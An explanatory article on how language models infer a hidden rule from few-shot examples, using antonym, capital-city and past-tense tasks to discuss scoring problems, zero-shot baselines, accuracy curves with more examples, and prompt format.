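# How language models infer a hidden rule from examples: antonyms, capital cities and verb tenses as tests

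## Inferring a rule from examples in a prompt

Large language models can do many tasks that nobody has described to them, as long as the text they receive contains a few worked examples. Researchers call this in-context learning. Here is a complete prompt of the simplest kind:

France → Paris, Kenya → Nairobi, Peru → Lima, Japan →

A language model will usually continue this line with "Tokyo". The model receives only the line, which consists of seven place names, four arrows and three commas, and it supplies the text that comes next. The prompt contains no question or instruction, no word that means "capital", and nothing that marks the first three pairs as examples and "Japan" as a test. Many other words go with Japan ("yen", "Asia", "Osaka"), and the three pairs are the only evidence in the prompt about which kind of word should follow.

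Each complete pair, such as "Kenya → Nairobi", is an example. The last input, "Japan", whose output is missing, is the query. The mapping that all the examples follow, here from a country to its capital, is the hidden rule, or simply the task; it is hidden only in the sense that the prompt never names it. Task inference means working out from the examples which rule applies. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write such a prompt as

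p = [(x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N), x_q]

where each x is an input, each y is the output that belongs to it, and x_q is the query. The model gets the query right if it ranks the correct output y_q above every other continuation. A prompt with n examples before the query is an n-shot prompt. The line above is therefore three-shot, and "Japan →" on its own is zero-shot.

### From next-word prediction to in-context learning

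A language model is first trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. During this pretraining, developers feed the model a very large body of text, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that govern its computation, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that this objective leaves open how a model meets it. Counts of which words tend to follow which, stored facts and general rules would each help a model predict the next token, and a single model may well use all of them at once.

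In-context learning happens after this training, with the weights fixed. The historical starting point is OpenAI's GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models on 300 billion tokens each, the largest with 175 billion weights, and tested them on more than two dozen datasets without further training. Their few-shot prompts typically held 10 to 100 examples, about as many as fit in the model's window of 2,048 tokens. The gap between scores with and without examples was often wider for larger models.

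Examples can also show a model what form the answer should take. Brown and colleagues tested this with LAMBADA, a collection of passages with the last word missing. The ordinary format doesn't indicate that exactly one word should follow, so a language model spreads its probability over continuations that run past the end of the sentence. They rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank sentences, each followed by an arrow and the missing word. With several of these in the prompt, GPT-3 got 86.4% right, compared with 76.2% in the ordinary format with no examples. With one example it got only 72.5%, and they suggest that models may need several examples to recognise the pattern.

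The Stanford AI Lab, in a post on the subject, finds it puzzling that the model can learn from examples when it was trained to continue documents. A series of unconnected pairs is a rather unlikely document. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a task from the prompt or recognises one from pretraining. The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context*, an overview of the early research, reviewed the competing explanations without endorsing one.

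Brown and colleagues use "zero-shot" for a prompt that has no examples but does include an instruction in plain English. In most of the word-task experiments, a zero-shot prompt is only the query, which carries almost no information about the task, so zero-shot scores from the two settings are not comparable. The models also differ. To study the inside of a model, researchers must be able to download, read and alter its weights, so most of the word-task experiments use open models with roughly 3 to 70 billion weights, which were far from the strongest systems of their day.

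### What "concept" means here

A model that answers "Tokyo" may or may not have the concept of a capital city, depending on what "concept" means. The literature uses the word in several ways.

*Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) gives the definition that suits the word tasks. It defines a concept as the unstated object that fixes how outputs depend on inputs, whether written as a rule, a function or a program. If c is the concept, then y = c(x) holds for every example, and the same c supplies the output for the query. Unlike a list of the examples, c extends to new inputs. A list of the three pairs France–Paris, Kenya–Nairobi and Peru–Lima fits the examples but gives no answer for Japan, while the relation between countries and capitals gives an answer for every country.

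Psychologists more often use "concept" to mean a category with members. A person has the concept "bird" if they can tell birds from bats, and the typical test question is whether a given thing belongs. Paris, Nairobi and Lima all belong to the category "capital city", but a model that had picked up only the category could answer "Oslo", or repeat "Lima", when the correct answer is "Tokyo". To answer correctly, it needs the relation that ties each capital to its own country. One can also treat a category as a function whose only outputs are "yes" and "no". The artificial concepts in the experiments of Liu and colleagues are of this sort. Each input is a set of attributes with the levels low, medium or high, and a rule over some of the attributes decides between two labels. Their results are therefore a somewhat indirect guide to antonyms and capitals.

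The sources also use "concept" in two other senses. In the Stanford AI Lab's post, a concept is a bundle of document-level statistics. Its concept of news topics includes the words used in news stories, the way journalists write them, and the relation between a story and its topic, so the input–output relation is only one part of the concept. Beckmann and Queloz use the word for whatever unifies the many appearances of one thing. Their example is an internal feature of the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to different descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in different languages, and to pictures of it. A model could have a concept of Japan and a concept of Tokyo in this sense without having a rule that leads from one to the other.

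Liu and colleagues also count two concepts as the same only if they produce the same output for every possible input. By this test, "capital of" and "largest city of" are different concepts. The opening prompt fits both, because Paris, Nairobi and Lima are also the largest cities in their countries, and so is Tokyo. A fourth pair, "Canada → Ottawa", would rule out the largest-city reading.

The choice of examples also matters in practice. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) reports a small test that maps countries to sports. One set of prompts used distinctive national or traditional sports, which leave little doubt about the rule. The other used sports associated with the country for any of several reasons. Accuracy was consistently higher with the distinctive sports. The experiment covers only one task and serves as a motivating illustration for a theory, but this is the result one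 would expect if the model has to work out the rule from the pairs.

### The parts of a transformer

The models in these experiments are transformers, a type of neural network. Beckmann and Queloz describe transformers as standard in OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models, although OpenAI has not disclosed the design of GPT-4 or GPT-5.

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, that is, a long list of numbers. At this stage the vector for "Japan" is the same whatever the surrounding text. It then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. This running vector, one for every token position, is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, it is just the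 sum of the original vector and everything that the layers have added so far, and what one layer writes there stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. In the notation of Todd and colleagues, the state at the last token after layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + m_ℓ + Σⱼ a_ℓj

Here h_(ℓ−1) is the state after the previous layer. The output of the layer's multilayer perceptron, a small network that processes each position separately, is m_ℓ. The outputs of the layer's attention heads are a_ℓj. After the final layer, the model converts the state at the last token into a probability for each possible next token.

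Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. A head computes a vector from the residual stream at each position it can draw on, takes a weighted average of these vectors, and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream at the current position. The weights depend on the text, so the same head can draw on different words in different prompts. At the final arrow of the capitals prompt, for instance, a head might put most of its weight on "Paris", "Nairobi" and "Lima", and so carry information about the examples' outputs to the position where the model predicts the answer. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters that features in much of this research, has 448 heads (28 layers of 16), and the largest Llama 2 model has 5,120 (80 layers of 64).

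Heads move information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the stream at "Paris" can hold information about France and Paris but none about Kenya. Only the last position has access to the entire prompt, and the model predicts the next token from the state there. For this reason, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) calls this position the natural place for any computation that depends on the full input. In the capitals prompt, the last token is the final arrow, so if the three pairs affect the answer, their influence has to reach the arrow's residual stream at some layer.

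In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied Google's Gemma 3 models and found that a simple classifier could identify which of 14 tasks a prompt contained from the state at tokens throughout the prompt. But when they copied states into a prompt without examples, the model did the task mainly when the state came from the token just before an answer.

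### Identifying a rule and carrying it out

To answer "Tokyo" a model needs to identify the rule, and it also needs to have the capital of Japan stored somewhere in its weights and be able to retrieve it. Several groups have built their account of in-context learning around this division. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, split the model's computation into a part that maps the examples to a compact description of the rule and a part that applies the description to the query. Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, put the same idea in terms of probability. For a finite list of candidate rules, their formula becomes

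P(answer | query, examples) = Σ over rules of P(rule | examples) × P(answer | query, rule)

The first factor measures how far the examples narrow the possible rules to one, and the second measures how well the model can apply that rule.

Accuracy measures the combined result of inferring the rule and applying it. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the capital rule and, given that rule, 0.8 to the right city. If no other rule leads to that city, the model has a 0.72 chance of answering correctly. A second model that assigns 0.75 to the rule and 0.96 to the city has the same chance. Their scores don't show that the first model's main weakness is geography, while the second's is inferring the rule.

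Todd and colleagues roughly controlled for what a model knows by scoring only queries that it answered correctly after ten examples. Without examples, GPT-J answered an average of 5.5% of these queries correctly across six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and past tenses, and the largest Llama 2 model answered 8.2%. A lack of stored facts can hardly explain these low scores, since the models had answered the same queries correctly when given examples. Examples also show what sort of word the answer should be, so the rule may not be all that the models lacked. When Todd and colleagues shuffled the outputs among the inputs, so that no rule connected them, GPT-J still answered 39.1% correctly.

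Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, asked Llama-3.1-8B for antonyms of the same set of words while varying the wording of the instruction or the number of examples. Accuracy differed by as much as a factor of four between prompts, although the model's knowledge of antonyms was the same each time. They also translated the output of individual attention heads into the vocabulary words it most resembles, and found signs that different heads represent the task and the answer. For the prompt "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:", some heads translate to "cities" and similar words, which describe the task, and others to the answer, "Tokyo". Boosting the heads that describe the task corrected the model's answers on some of the prompts it had failed, which is fairly direct evidence that it failed them because it represented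 the task weakly, not because it lacked a fact.

Theory also suggests that identifying the task should be the quick part. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, prove that an ideal predictor's uncertainty about which type of task a prompt contains shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. The remaining error then depends on how hard the task itself is. Their proof concerns numerical functions, where the predictor must still estimate the particular function from the examples. The result is at most suggestive for the word tasks, because a model cannot estimate one capital city from others.

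Suppose the opening prompt ends in "Canada" instead of "Japan", and the model answers "Toronto". It may have inferred the capital rule and retrieved the wrong city, or inferred the largest-city rule and retrieved the right one. The answer scores zero in both cases, just as "Tokyo" would earn full marks on the original prompt under either rule. The central question about these tests is how to determine which rule the model inferred from the examples, and how much of its success or failure is due to that rule rather than to how well it applied it.

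## What antonyms, capitals and past tenses each test

Papers on in-context learning often average accuracy on antonyms, capitals, past tenses and a few other word tasks into one figure, though these tasks require quite different things of a model. In Hendel and colleagues' results, for example, a correct past tense is much better evidence that the model inferred the task than a correct antonym is.

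### Three kinds of relation

Antonyms are usually the same part of speech, so in "hot → cold, up → down" the outputs look much like the inputs. A model can infer little about the rule from the outputs alone and has to compare the two words in each pair. The relation also runs both ways, so "big → small" and "small → big" are equally good examples. Todd and colleagues point out that this is why no fixed offset between word vectors could produce antonyms. Many words also have more than one opposite. For example, "simple" can go with "difficult" or "complex".

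In the capitals task, every input is a country and every output is a city, so the outputs reveal most of the rule. A model that has inferred only that the answer should be a city will be right about France, Kenya, Peru and Japan if it names the city it associates most strongly with each country. The harder part is recalling the facts. A model that hasn't learned that Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso will get that example wrong even if it has inferred the rule.

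Most past-tense examples show the rule in their spelling, since "adapt → adapted" repeats the input and adds an ending. A model that has learned the ending can apply it to a verb it has rarely seen in training, but it has to have memorised exceptions such as "go → went". A few verbs, such as "cut", don't change at all, so they fit a copying rule equally well. Regular verbs are also ambiguous because "walk → walked" fits both the simple past and the participle ("has walked"). Only an irregular verb with a different form for each, such as "go" ("went", "gone"), separates the two.

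Accuracy also depends on the direction of the conversion. Jhingran (2026), in *Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't*, tested two versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with ten examples in the prompt. The models correctly converted 82% and 88% of present-tense verbs to the past, but only 18% and 13% of past-tense verbs to the present. Jhingran then trained a small add-on network to adjust GPT-2's internal state for the task, which raised past-to-present accuracy to 89% and 85% on verbs outside the training set. GPT-2 could evidently do the conversion but had not inferred the task from the ten examples.

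Hendel and colleagues classify antonyms and past tenses as linguistic tasks and capitals as a knowledge task, and *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) does the same. The grouping is reasonable, but in experiments antonyms often behave more like capitals than past tenses.

### Where the word lists come from

Several later studies reuse the lists that Todd and colleagues compiled. Their antonym list started from a collection that Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu published in 2017. According to *Antonym vs Synonym Distinction using InterlaCed Encoder NETworks (ICE-NET)* (2024), that collection draws on two dictionary resources, WordNet and Wordnik, and contains about as many synonym pairs as antonym pairs. The totals in *Antonym-Synonym Classification Based on New Sub-space Embeddings* (2019) add up to 15,632 adjective, noun and verb pairs, so roughly 7,800 should be antonyms. Todd and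 colleagues removed duplicates and kept only pairs in which both words are single tokens. Where a word had several antonyms, they prompted GPT-4 with ten examples and kept one answer after checking it by hand. That left 2,398 pairs, a little under a third of the original antonyms.

Both steps probably make the task easier. Single tokens mostly represent common strings, so the single-token rule removes many rare words. A language model also helped choose which answer to keep, so the answer key may favour antonyms that language models tend to produce.

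For capitals, Todd and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a list of countries and then for the capital of each, which gave 197 pairs. They also had ChatGPT write the verb list, then corrected its mistakes by hand. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reused the verb list in *In-Context Learning State Vector with Inner and Momentum Optimization* and count 293 pairs in it.

Hendel and colleagues used other sources: a public list of English synonyms and antonyms, a table of verb conjugations, and, for capitals, a set of facts that Meng and colleagues had introduced in 2022. Two tasks with the same name may also be different mappings. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) uses both Todd and colleagues' lists and an older collection made for word2vec, an early method of representing words as vectors. In the older collection, the past-tense pairs go from the "-ing" form to the past tense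 ("jumping" to "jumped"), and the capital pairs go from the capital to its country ("Valletta" to "Malta").

These lists belong to larger suites. Hendel and colleagues use 18 tasks, which they divide into algorithmic, translation, linguistic and knowledge tasks. Todd and colleagues assembled more than 40. They separate tasks whose answer appears in the prompt, such as picking the first item from a list, from tasks whose answer does not, and they put antonyms, capitals and past tenses in the second group. In *Instruction Induction*, Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022) asked models to put the rule into words, and their 24 tasks include antonyms but not capitals or past tenses. Antonyms are therefore the only one of the three tasks to appear in every suite, but they are also the hardest to score.

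### What counts as a right answer

Suppose the query in an antonym test is "simple", the answer key lists "difficult", and the model answers "complex". Exact-match scoring marks this wrong, although the model has very likely inferred the task. Honovich and colleagues score antonyms by exact match, after converting the first sentence of the output to lower case, and GPT-3 still got 84% right with five examples. On synonyms it got 9%, even though they accepted any output that contained the expected word. Four out of five people could describe the synonym task from five examples, so the task is not especially obscure. A more likely cause of the low score is that most words have many synonyms and the key lists only one.

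The same problem probably lowers antonym scores elsewhere. Hendel and colleagues report accuracy with examples of 0.74 to 0.82 on antonyms and 0.92 to 1.00 on past tenses. LLaMA 30B, about four times the size of LLaMA 7B, scores only 0.06 higher on antonyms, as we would expect if some of the remaining errors are in the answer key.

Todd and colleagues check only whether the model's top-ranked next token is the first token of the expected answer. This requires no text generation, but it can count wrong answers as correct. The capitals of Haiti, Mauritius, Papua New Guinea, Trinidad and Tobago, and Vanuatu all begin with "Port", so a model that is about to write "Port Louis" can be marked correct for Haiti. A model that merely repeats the query can also be marked correct, because "Mexico" is the start of "Mexico City", and the bare verb is the start of its past tense where the tokenizer splits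 off the ending. Hendel and colleagues avoid this by using only single-token answers, which presumably excludes many capitals with unusual names.

In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) compare the whole first line of the output with the answer, ignoring accents and capital letters and accepting a few variants. By this measure, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about half a billion weights, got 93.6% of antonyms right with 16 examples. GPT-J, which has twelve times as many weights, got 59.2% right in tests by Li, Liu and colleagues, with ten examples from the 2,398-pair list. Qwen is a much newer model, but Skianis and Likas also used a far shorter antonym list, with at most 236 pairs, so it is hard to know how much of the gap is due to the models.

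### Accuracy with no examples

A correct answer after ten examples shows little about inference if the model would have given the same answer without any. Hendel and colleagues checked for this by giving each model only the query and an arrow, with no examples. Their appendix reports the results by task for seven open models: GPT-J, three of Meta's original LLaMA models, and three from the Pythia family. Each cell in the table below gives accuracy without examples, then accuracy with them.

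| Model | Antonyms | Capitals | Past tenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 0.43 / 0.78 | 0.19 / 0.80 | 0.02 / 0.96 |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.33 / 0.76 | 0.28 / 0.86 | 0.02 / 0.92 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.19 / 0.80 | 0.17 / 0.86 | 0.01 / 0.98 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.37 / 0.82 | 0.27 / 0.88 | 0.02 / 1.00 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.37 / 0.76 | 0.18 / 0.76 | 0.03 / 0.92 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.33 / 0.74 | 0.21 / 0.82 | 0.02 / 0.96 |
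| Pythia 12B | 0.34 / 0.74 | 0.19 / 0.82 | 0.01 / 0.94 |

With no examples, six of the seven models get at least a third of the antonyms right, but none gets more than 3% of the past tenses. GPT-J's accuracy on antonyms is 43% without examples and 78% with them. If the examples never turn a right answer into a wrong one, GPT-J needs them to answer 35% of the antonym queries and 94% of the past-tense queries correctly. More than half of its correct antonyms could then come from a tendency to follow a word with its opposite, rather than from inferring the rule. A task that a model can often solve without examples is therefore a weak test of task inference, even if the few-shot score is high.

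Opposites tend to occur together in ordinary text. *A Uniform Approach to Analogies, Synonyms, Antonyms, and Associations* (2008) describes earlier work that used two patterns, "from X to Y" and "either X or Y", to tell antonyms from synonyms, because synonyms very rarely appear in them. An arrow between two words may work rather like "from … to" and so hint at an antonym. An arrow after a verb gives no comparable hint, since "walk →" could continue with "walked", "walking" or "run". Hendel and colleagues also tested the "-ing" form, and all seven models scored 0.00 on it without examples.

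These baselines don't carry over to other experiments, however. Li, Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-J with an arrow as the separator, but they used Todd and colleagues' word lists. Without examples, GPT-J got 8.1% of antonyms, 1.8% of capitals and 19.4% of past tenses right. Past tenses scored highest here, although they scored lowest in the table. Llama 2 7B scored 1.0% on antonyms and zero on the other two. Skianis and Likas put the labels "Input" and "Output" around the query, and Qwen scored 0.0% on antonyms, 1.9% on capitals and 0.0% on past tenses, usually because it repeated the input. The different word lists probably explain some of the disagreement. First-token scoring may also have raised GPT-J's past-tense score, if repeating the verb sometimes counted as correct. Because the baseline depends on the word list, format and model, researchers need to measure it in each experiment.

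A task with a baseline near zero can still be a poor test, because examples can stop a model from repeating the query even if they don't convey the rule. Todd and colleagues include a task only if the model does better than it would by always giving the most common answer. That check helps little with capitals, since always giving the same answer scores only about 0.5% on a list of 197.

### Memorised pairs and common words

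A model that does well on these tasks has probably seen many of the pairs during pretraining, since lists of capitals and tables of irregular verbs are all over the web. This matters little for capitals, because the model can only answer from memory, and the test can still show whether it infers from the examples that it should give the capital rather than, say, the currency. With past tenses, an experimenter can avoid memorized pairs by inventing a verb, such as "to blick", and checking whether the model writes "blicked". This method doesn't work for capitals, because an invented country has no correct answer.

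Skianis and Likas gave a much stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, access to Qwen's weights, a one-sentence description of the task and a list of words without their answers. They asked it to edit the weights so that Qwen would do the task with no examples. For past tenses, Gemini combined a general change with a set of memorised irregular verbs, and Qwen scored 87% on words that Gemini had not seen. For antonyms and capitals, however, Gemini stored answers one at a time, and accuracy on unseen words was 17% at best.

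Training can, however, draw on pairs that the model has already stored. When Skianis and Likas simply trained Qwen further on 16 pairs, it got 90.5% of the remaining antonyms and 88.6% of the remaining capitals right. The 16 pairs didn't include those other capitals, so Qwen must already have stored most of them and only needed training to retrieve them. Jhingran is more pessimistic after testing GPT-2, whose larger version scored only 0.35 on antonyms with the add-on network in place of examples, compared with 0.80 with ten examples in the prompt. Jhingran argues that antonyms amount to a lookup table that such a method cannot supply. The Qwen results suggest that GPT-2 or the add-on network limited the score more than the antonyms did.

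Reversible pairs also cause problems when researchers split a list into training and test items. If "small → big" is in one part and "big → small" is in the other, the test item is no longer new. Jhingran found that with simple random splits, 55–79% of the test pairs for one direction of a relation appeared in reverse among the training pairs for the other, and prevented this by keeping both orders of a pair on the same side. The risk is small for ordinary prompts. Even if all 2,398 antonym pairs also appeared in reverse in the list, a ten-example prompt would include the reverse of its query only about 0.4% of the time.

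Word frequency is harder to control. There is far more text about France than about Tuvalu, so a model's mistakes on capitals will tend to involve small countries and come from missing facts. For their plural task, Honovich and colleagues used only nouns that were among the 10,000 most frequent words in a large corpus and whose plurals appeared there at least 50 times. To deal with missing facts, Todd and colleagues drop the queries that a model gets wrong after ten examples, but this also removes queries that the model gets wrong because it took the rule to be "largest city". Their GPT-J results barely changed when they put the dropped queries back.

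## How accuracy changes with the number of examples

On most word tasks, a model's accuracy rises steeply with the first few examples and then levels off. Todd and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of examples for 25 tasks with GPT-J and 26 with Llama 2 13B, all of which require the model to supply the answer rather than pick it out of the query. Many of the curves flatten after a few examples. A few never rise above chance, such as Llama 2 13B's curve for capitalising the second letter of a word.

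When accuracy on capitals stops improving with more examples, the curve alone doesn't show why. The model may not have fully inferred the rule, or it may have inferred the rule much earlier but never learned the remaining capitals during training.

### Curves for a small model

Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) give exact figures for Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*. They chose five tasks that the model does well: forming past tenses, naming capital cities, naming an athlete's sport, capitalising the first letter of a word, and copying a word. Their prompts put each pair on its own line, with a tab between input and output. The model has to write out the whole answer, so "Port" is marked wrong when the answer is Port Louis. Each score comes from 100 queries.

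| Task | 1 example | 3 examples | 5 examples | 7 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tenses | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Capitals | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Athlete to sport | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Capitalising | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Copying | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Accuracy on past tenses and capitalising improves a great deal between one example and three. Accuracy on capital cities starts higher, gains ten points and then levels off. With 100 queries, a score near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.03, so the small changes after the third example could be noise.

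The dip at five examples is odd because it appears in all five tasks. It is hard to see why two extra examples would make a model worse at copying a word, and the scores recover at seven. The most likely cause is something peculiar to that batch of prompts. A single dip in a published curve is weak evidence that more examples reduce accuracy.

### Tasks that need more examples

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, compared LLaMA-7B's accuracy on capitals with its accuracy on a rule it could not have known beforehand. On capitals, one example raised accuracy from 0 to 70%, and further examples added little. Some of that first jump probably comes from learning what kind of answer to give, since Hendel and colleagues, using different prompts, measured 28% accuracy for the same model with no examples.

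In the other task, the input is a string of one to ten random characters. The correct output is 0 if the string has fewer than six characters and 1 otherwise, so the output for "wkc" is 0. Guessing would score 50%. Zheng and colleagues gave the model between 1 and 16 examples, and accuracy passed 80% only with more than seven.

A single example reveals more in the capital-cities task than in the string-length task. "Kenya → Nairobi" points to a relation the model has seen many times, whereas "wkc → 0" fits a cut-off at any length above three, as well as rules about vowels or particular letters. Even an ideal learner would therefore improve gradually on string length. Suppose a learner already knows that short strings get 0 and long ones get 1, and only has to find the cut-off. If all ten lengths are equally common and the learner guesses whenever the examples don't settle the answer, it will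 be right 65% of the time after one example, 92% after seven and 98% after sixteen. LLaMA-7B was still at around 80% after seven. It also had to work out that length mattered, and it may be bad at counting characters because it receives text as tokens, not letters.

Some of Zheng and colleagues' other categorisation tasks were harder still. In one, the input is a pair of numbers, and the output is 1 if the second is at least as large as the first. LLaMA-7B scored 57% with eight examples and 71% with sixteen, so accuracy was still rising over a range where accuracy on capitals had long been flat.

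Li and colleagues tested newer models with longer prompts. They gave Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models with 4 to 27 billion weights 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 examples on 14 short-answer tasks, including antonyms and capitals. More examples helped overall, and helped substantially on two counting tasks, such as saying how many of three words name a colour. Li and colleagues warn that their exact-match scoring understates accuracy on antonyms. The antonym scores are therefore a poor measure of absolute accuracy, but they are still useful for seeing how accuracy changes with the number of examples, because the scoring is the same throughout. The paper also cites earlier work on "many-shot" prompts, in which adding many examples improved performance on difficult tasks. Capitals leave little room for such gains, since even Gemma-2 2B is close to its best score after three examples.

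### Splitting the curve into two parts

The distinction between identifying a rule and applying it gives a simple way to read these curves:

accuracy after n examples ≈ R(n) × A

R(n) is the chance that the model has identified the rule after n examples, and A is its accuracy once it has. These two quantities are an explanatory device, not a model of what happens inside the network. Bayesian accounts derive R(n) from the evidence in each example, but here it is estimated from the scores.

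Take Gemma-2 2B, and assume that ten examples are always enough to identify the rule, so that R(10) = 1. Then A is simply the ten-example score: 0.99 for past tenses and 0.88 for capitals. Dividing the one-example scores by these values gives

R(1) = 0.62 / 0.99 ≈ 0.63 for past tenses

R(1) = 0.80 / 0.88 ≈ 0.91 for capitals

On this reading, the model infers the rule for capitals more easily than the rule for past tenses, but makes more mistakes applying it. With past tenses, the model often misses the rule at first but rarely gets a verb wrong once it has the rule. R(1) is high for capitals partly because naming a country's best-known city often gives the right answer.

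The approximation is rough. For capitals after three examples, it gives R(3) = 0.90 / 0.88, which is slightly more than 1, so it cannot be a probability. Sampling noise is enough to explain this. A more serious problem is that A may change with n, since examples also show the model how to write its answer. The formula also ignores correct answers that come from the wrong rule, as when a model follows "largest city" instead of "capital" and answers Tokyo for Japan.

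### Why a curve levels off

As R(n) approaches 1, accuracy approaches A. If a model knows 90% of the capitals on a list, its accuracy will level off at about 0.9 even if it infers the rule perfectly, because examples of other capitals can't teach it the ones it doesn't know.

A researcher can check for missing knowledge by naming the task outright. Gemma-2 2B missed 12 of its 100 capitals after ten examples. Two invented follow-up results show how its score of 0.88 could have opposite explanations. In both, the model is given the beginning of a sentence, such as "The capital city of Burkina Faso is", for all 100 countries, and it gets the original 88 right. If it still misses ten of the other 12, A is about 0.90 and R(10) is 0.88 / 0.90, or 0.98, so nearly all the errors come from missing facts. If it gets ten of the 12 right, A is about 0.98 and R(10) falls to 0.90, which means that the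 examples often failed to convey the rule.

The wording of the sentence matters, however. Yang and colleagues found large differences between instructions that asked for the same antonyms, so a researcher should try several wordings before concluding that a model lacks a fact. A researcher can also use the sentence to find which capitals a model knows, then test task inference on those alone. Unlike the filter that Todd and colleagues used, this method does not also remove failures of inference.

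Bakalova and colleagues tested three Gemma-2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights. Given ten examples, the models scored 0.88, 0.90 and 0.89 on capitals. The largest model presumably knows more geography, so it should have done clearly better if missing facts were limiting the smallest. The remaining errors, about a tenth of the answers, may have more to do with the answer key. The list came from ChatGPT, some countries have moved or renamed their capitals, and a variant spelling would count as an error. On athletes and their sports, the models scored 0.91, 0.96 and 0.97, which looks more like missing knowledge, although a difference of six queries in a hundred is weak evidence.

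Accuracy can also level off because the model never finds the rule. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) reports a test with 0, 5, 10 and 20 examples of various numerical relationships. When the rule was directly visible in the examples, accuracy rose from almost zero to 100% with five examples. When the outputs depended on a hidden non-linear combination of quantities, accuracy was still about 15% with twenty. The task doesn't depend on facts the model might lack, so failed inference is the more likely cause, though a model might also find the rule and then make an arithmetic mistake. GPT-2's low score on turning past-tense verbs into the present is a clearer case of failed inference, because Jhingran's add-on network showed that the model could do the conversion.

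### Which examples, and in what order

The number of examples is a crude measure of how much evidence a prompt contains. Bakalova and colleagues showed this by adding ambiguous verbs, such as "put" and "spread", to the past-tense task.

Gemma-2 2B scored 0.66 with one ordinary verb and two ambiguous ones, close to its 0.62 with one ordinary verb alone. It scored 0.95 with three ordinary verbs and seven ambiguous ones, close to its 0.96 with three ordinary verbs alone. Accuracy in these tests rose with the number of ordinary verbs, and the ambiguous ones neither helped nor hurt much. A prompt with ten examples may therefore work no better than one with three, if the other seven are ambiguous.

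*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* reports a similar result for much larger models. Its test included one task on countries and sports and another that maps companies to people, such as their founders. Two Qwen models, the larger with 235 billion weights, received two, four or eight examples from either a pool that identified the rule or a pool that left it ambiguous. The identifying examples gave higher accuracy on both tasks, and the gap generally grew with the number of examples.

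Examples can also raise accuracy by containing the answer. If one athlete in five on a list plays basketball, a prompt with one example has a 20% chance of containing the word "basketball", and a prompt with ten has an 89% chance. A model that copies an output from the prompt will therefore have more chances to be right as the prompt gets longer, and its accuracy will rise even if it gets no better at inferring the rule.

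*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* measured this effect in a conventionally trained model with 1 billion weights. Across 34 tasks with five examples each, average accuracy was 20.6%. It fell to 15.1% when the prompts excluded examples with the same answer as the query. Accuracy on knowledge tasks dropped from 18.1% to 12.4%, but accuracy on linguistic tasks stayed at 30.3%. The risk is small for capitals, because hardly any two countries share one, but much greater for tasks such as matching athletes to sports, where the same few answers recur.

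Evidence about the order of examples is less direct. Zheng and colleagues estimated how much each example influenced LLaMA-7B's answer. They found that later examples had more influence for capitals, but found no such trend for string length.

In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how the heads that carry task information to the last token in Gemma-2 2B divide their attention among examples. They calculated the average position of the examples, weighted by the attention each received. With three examples of capitals, the average was 2.16. An even spread would give 2, so later examples received slightly more attention. With ten examples, it was 5.44, compared with 5.5 for an even spread, so later examples no longer received more. The results for past tenses were almost identical.

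If attention is a reasonable guide to accuracy, the order of the examples should matter most in short prompts. It could matter a lot when only one of three examples identifies the rule. Attention is only indirect evidence of accuracy, so a direct test would be to shuffle the same examples and compare the scores.

### Format and model size

The symbols around the words also affect a model's answers. Todd and colleagues tested 20 formats besides their usual "Q:" and "A:", including "question" and "answer", "text" and "label", and "x" and "f(x)", on prompts with shuffled outputs. GPT-J averaged 32.3% on six tasks, with a standard deviation of 12.8 percentage points. In the usual format, it averaged 39.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points across random seeds. The wide spread suggests that even the kind of word to expect is easier for the model to infer from some formats than from others.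 Because the outputs were shuffled, we can't tell from these results how far the curves for properly paired examples would move.

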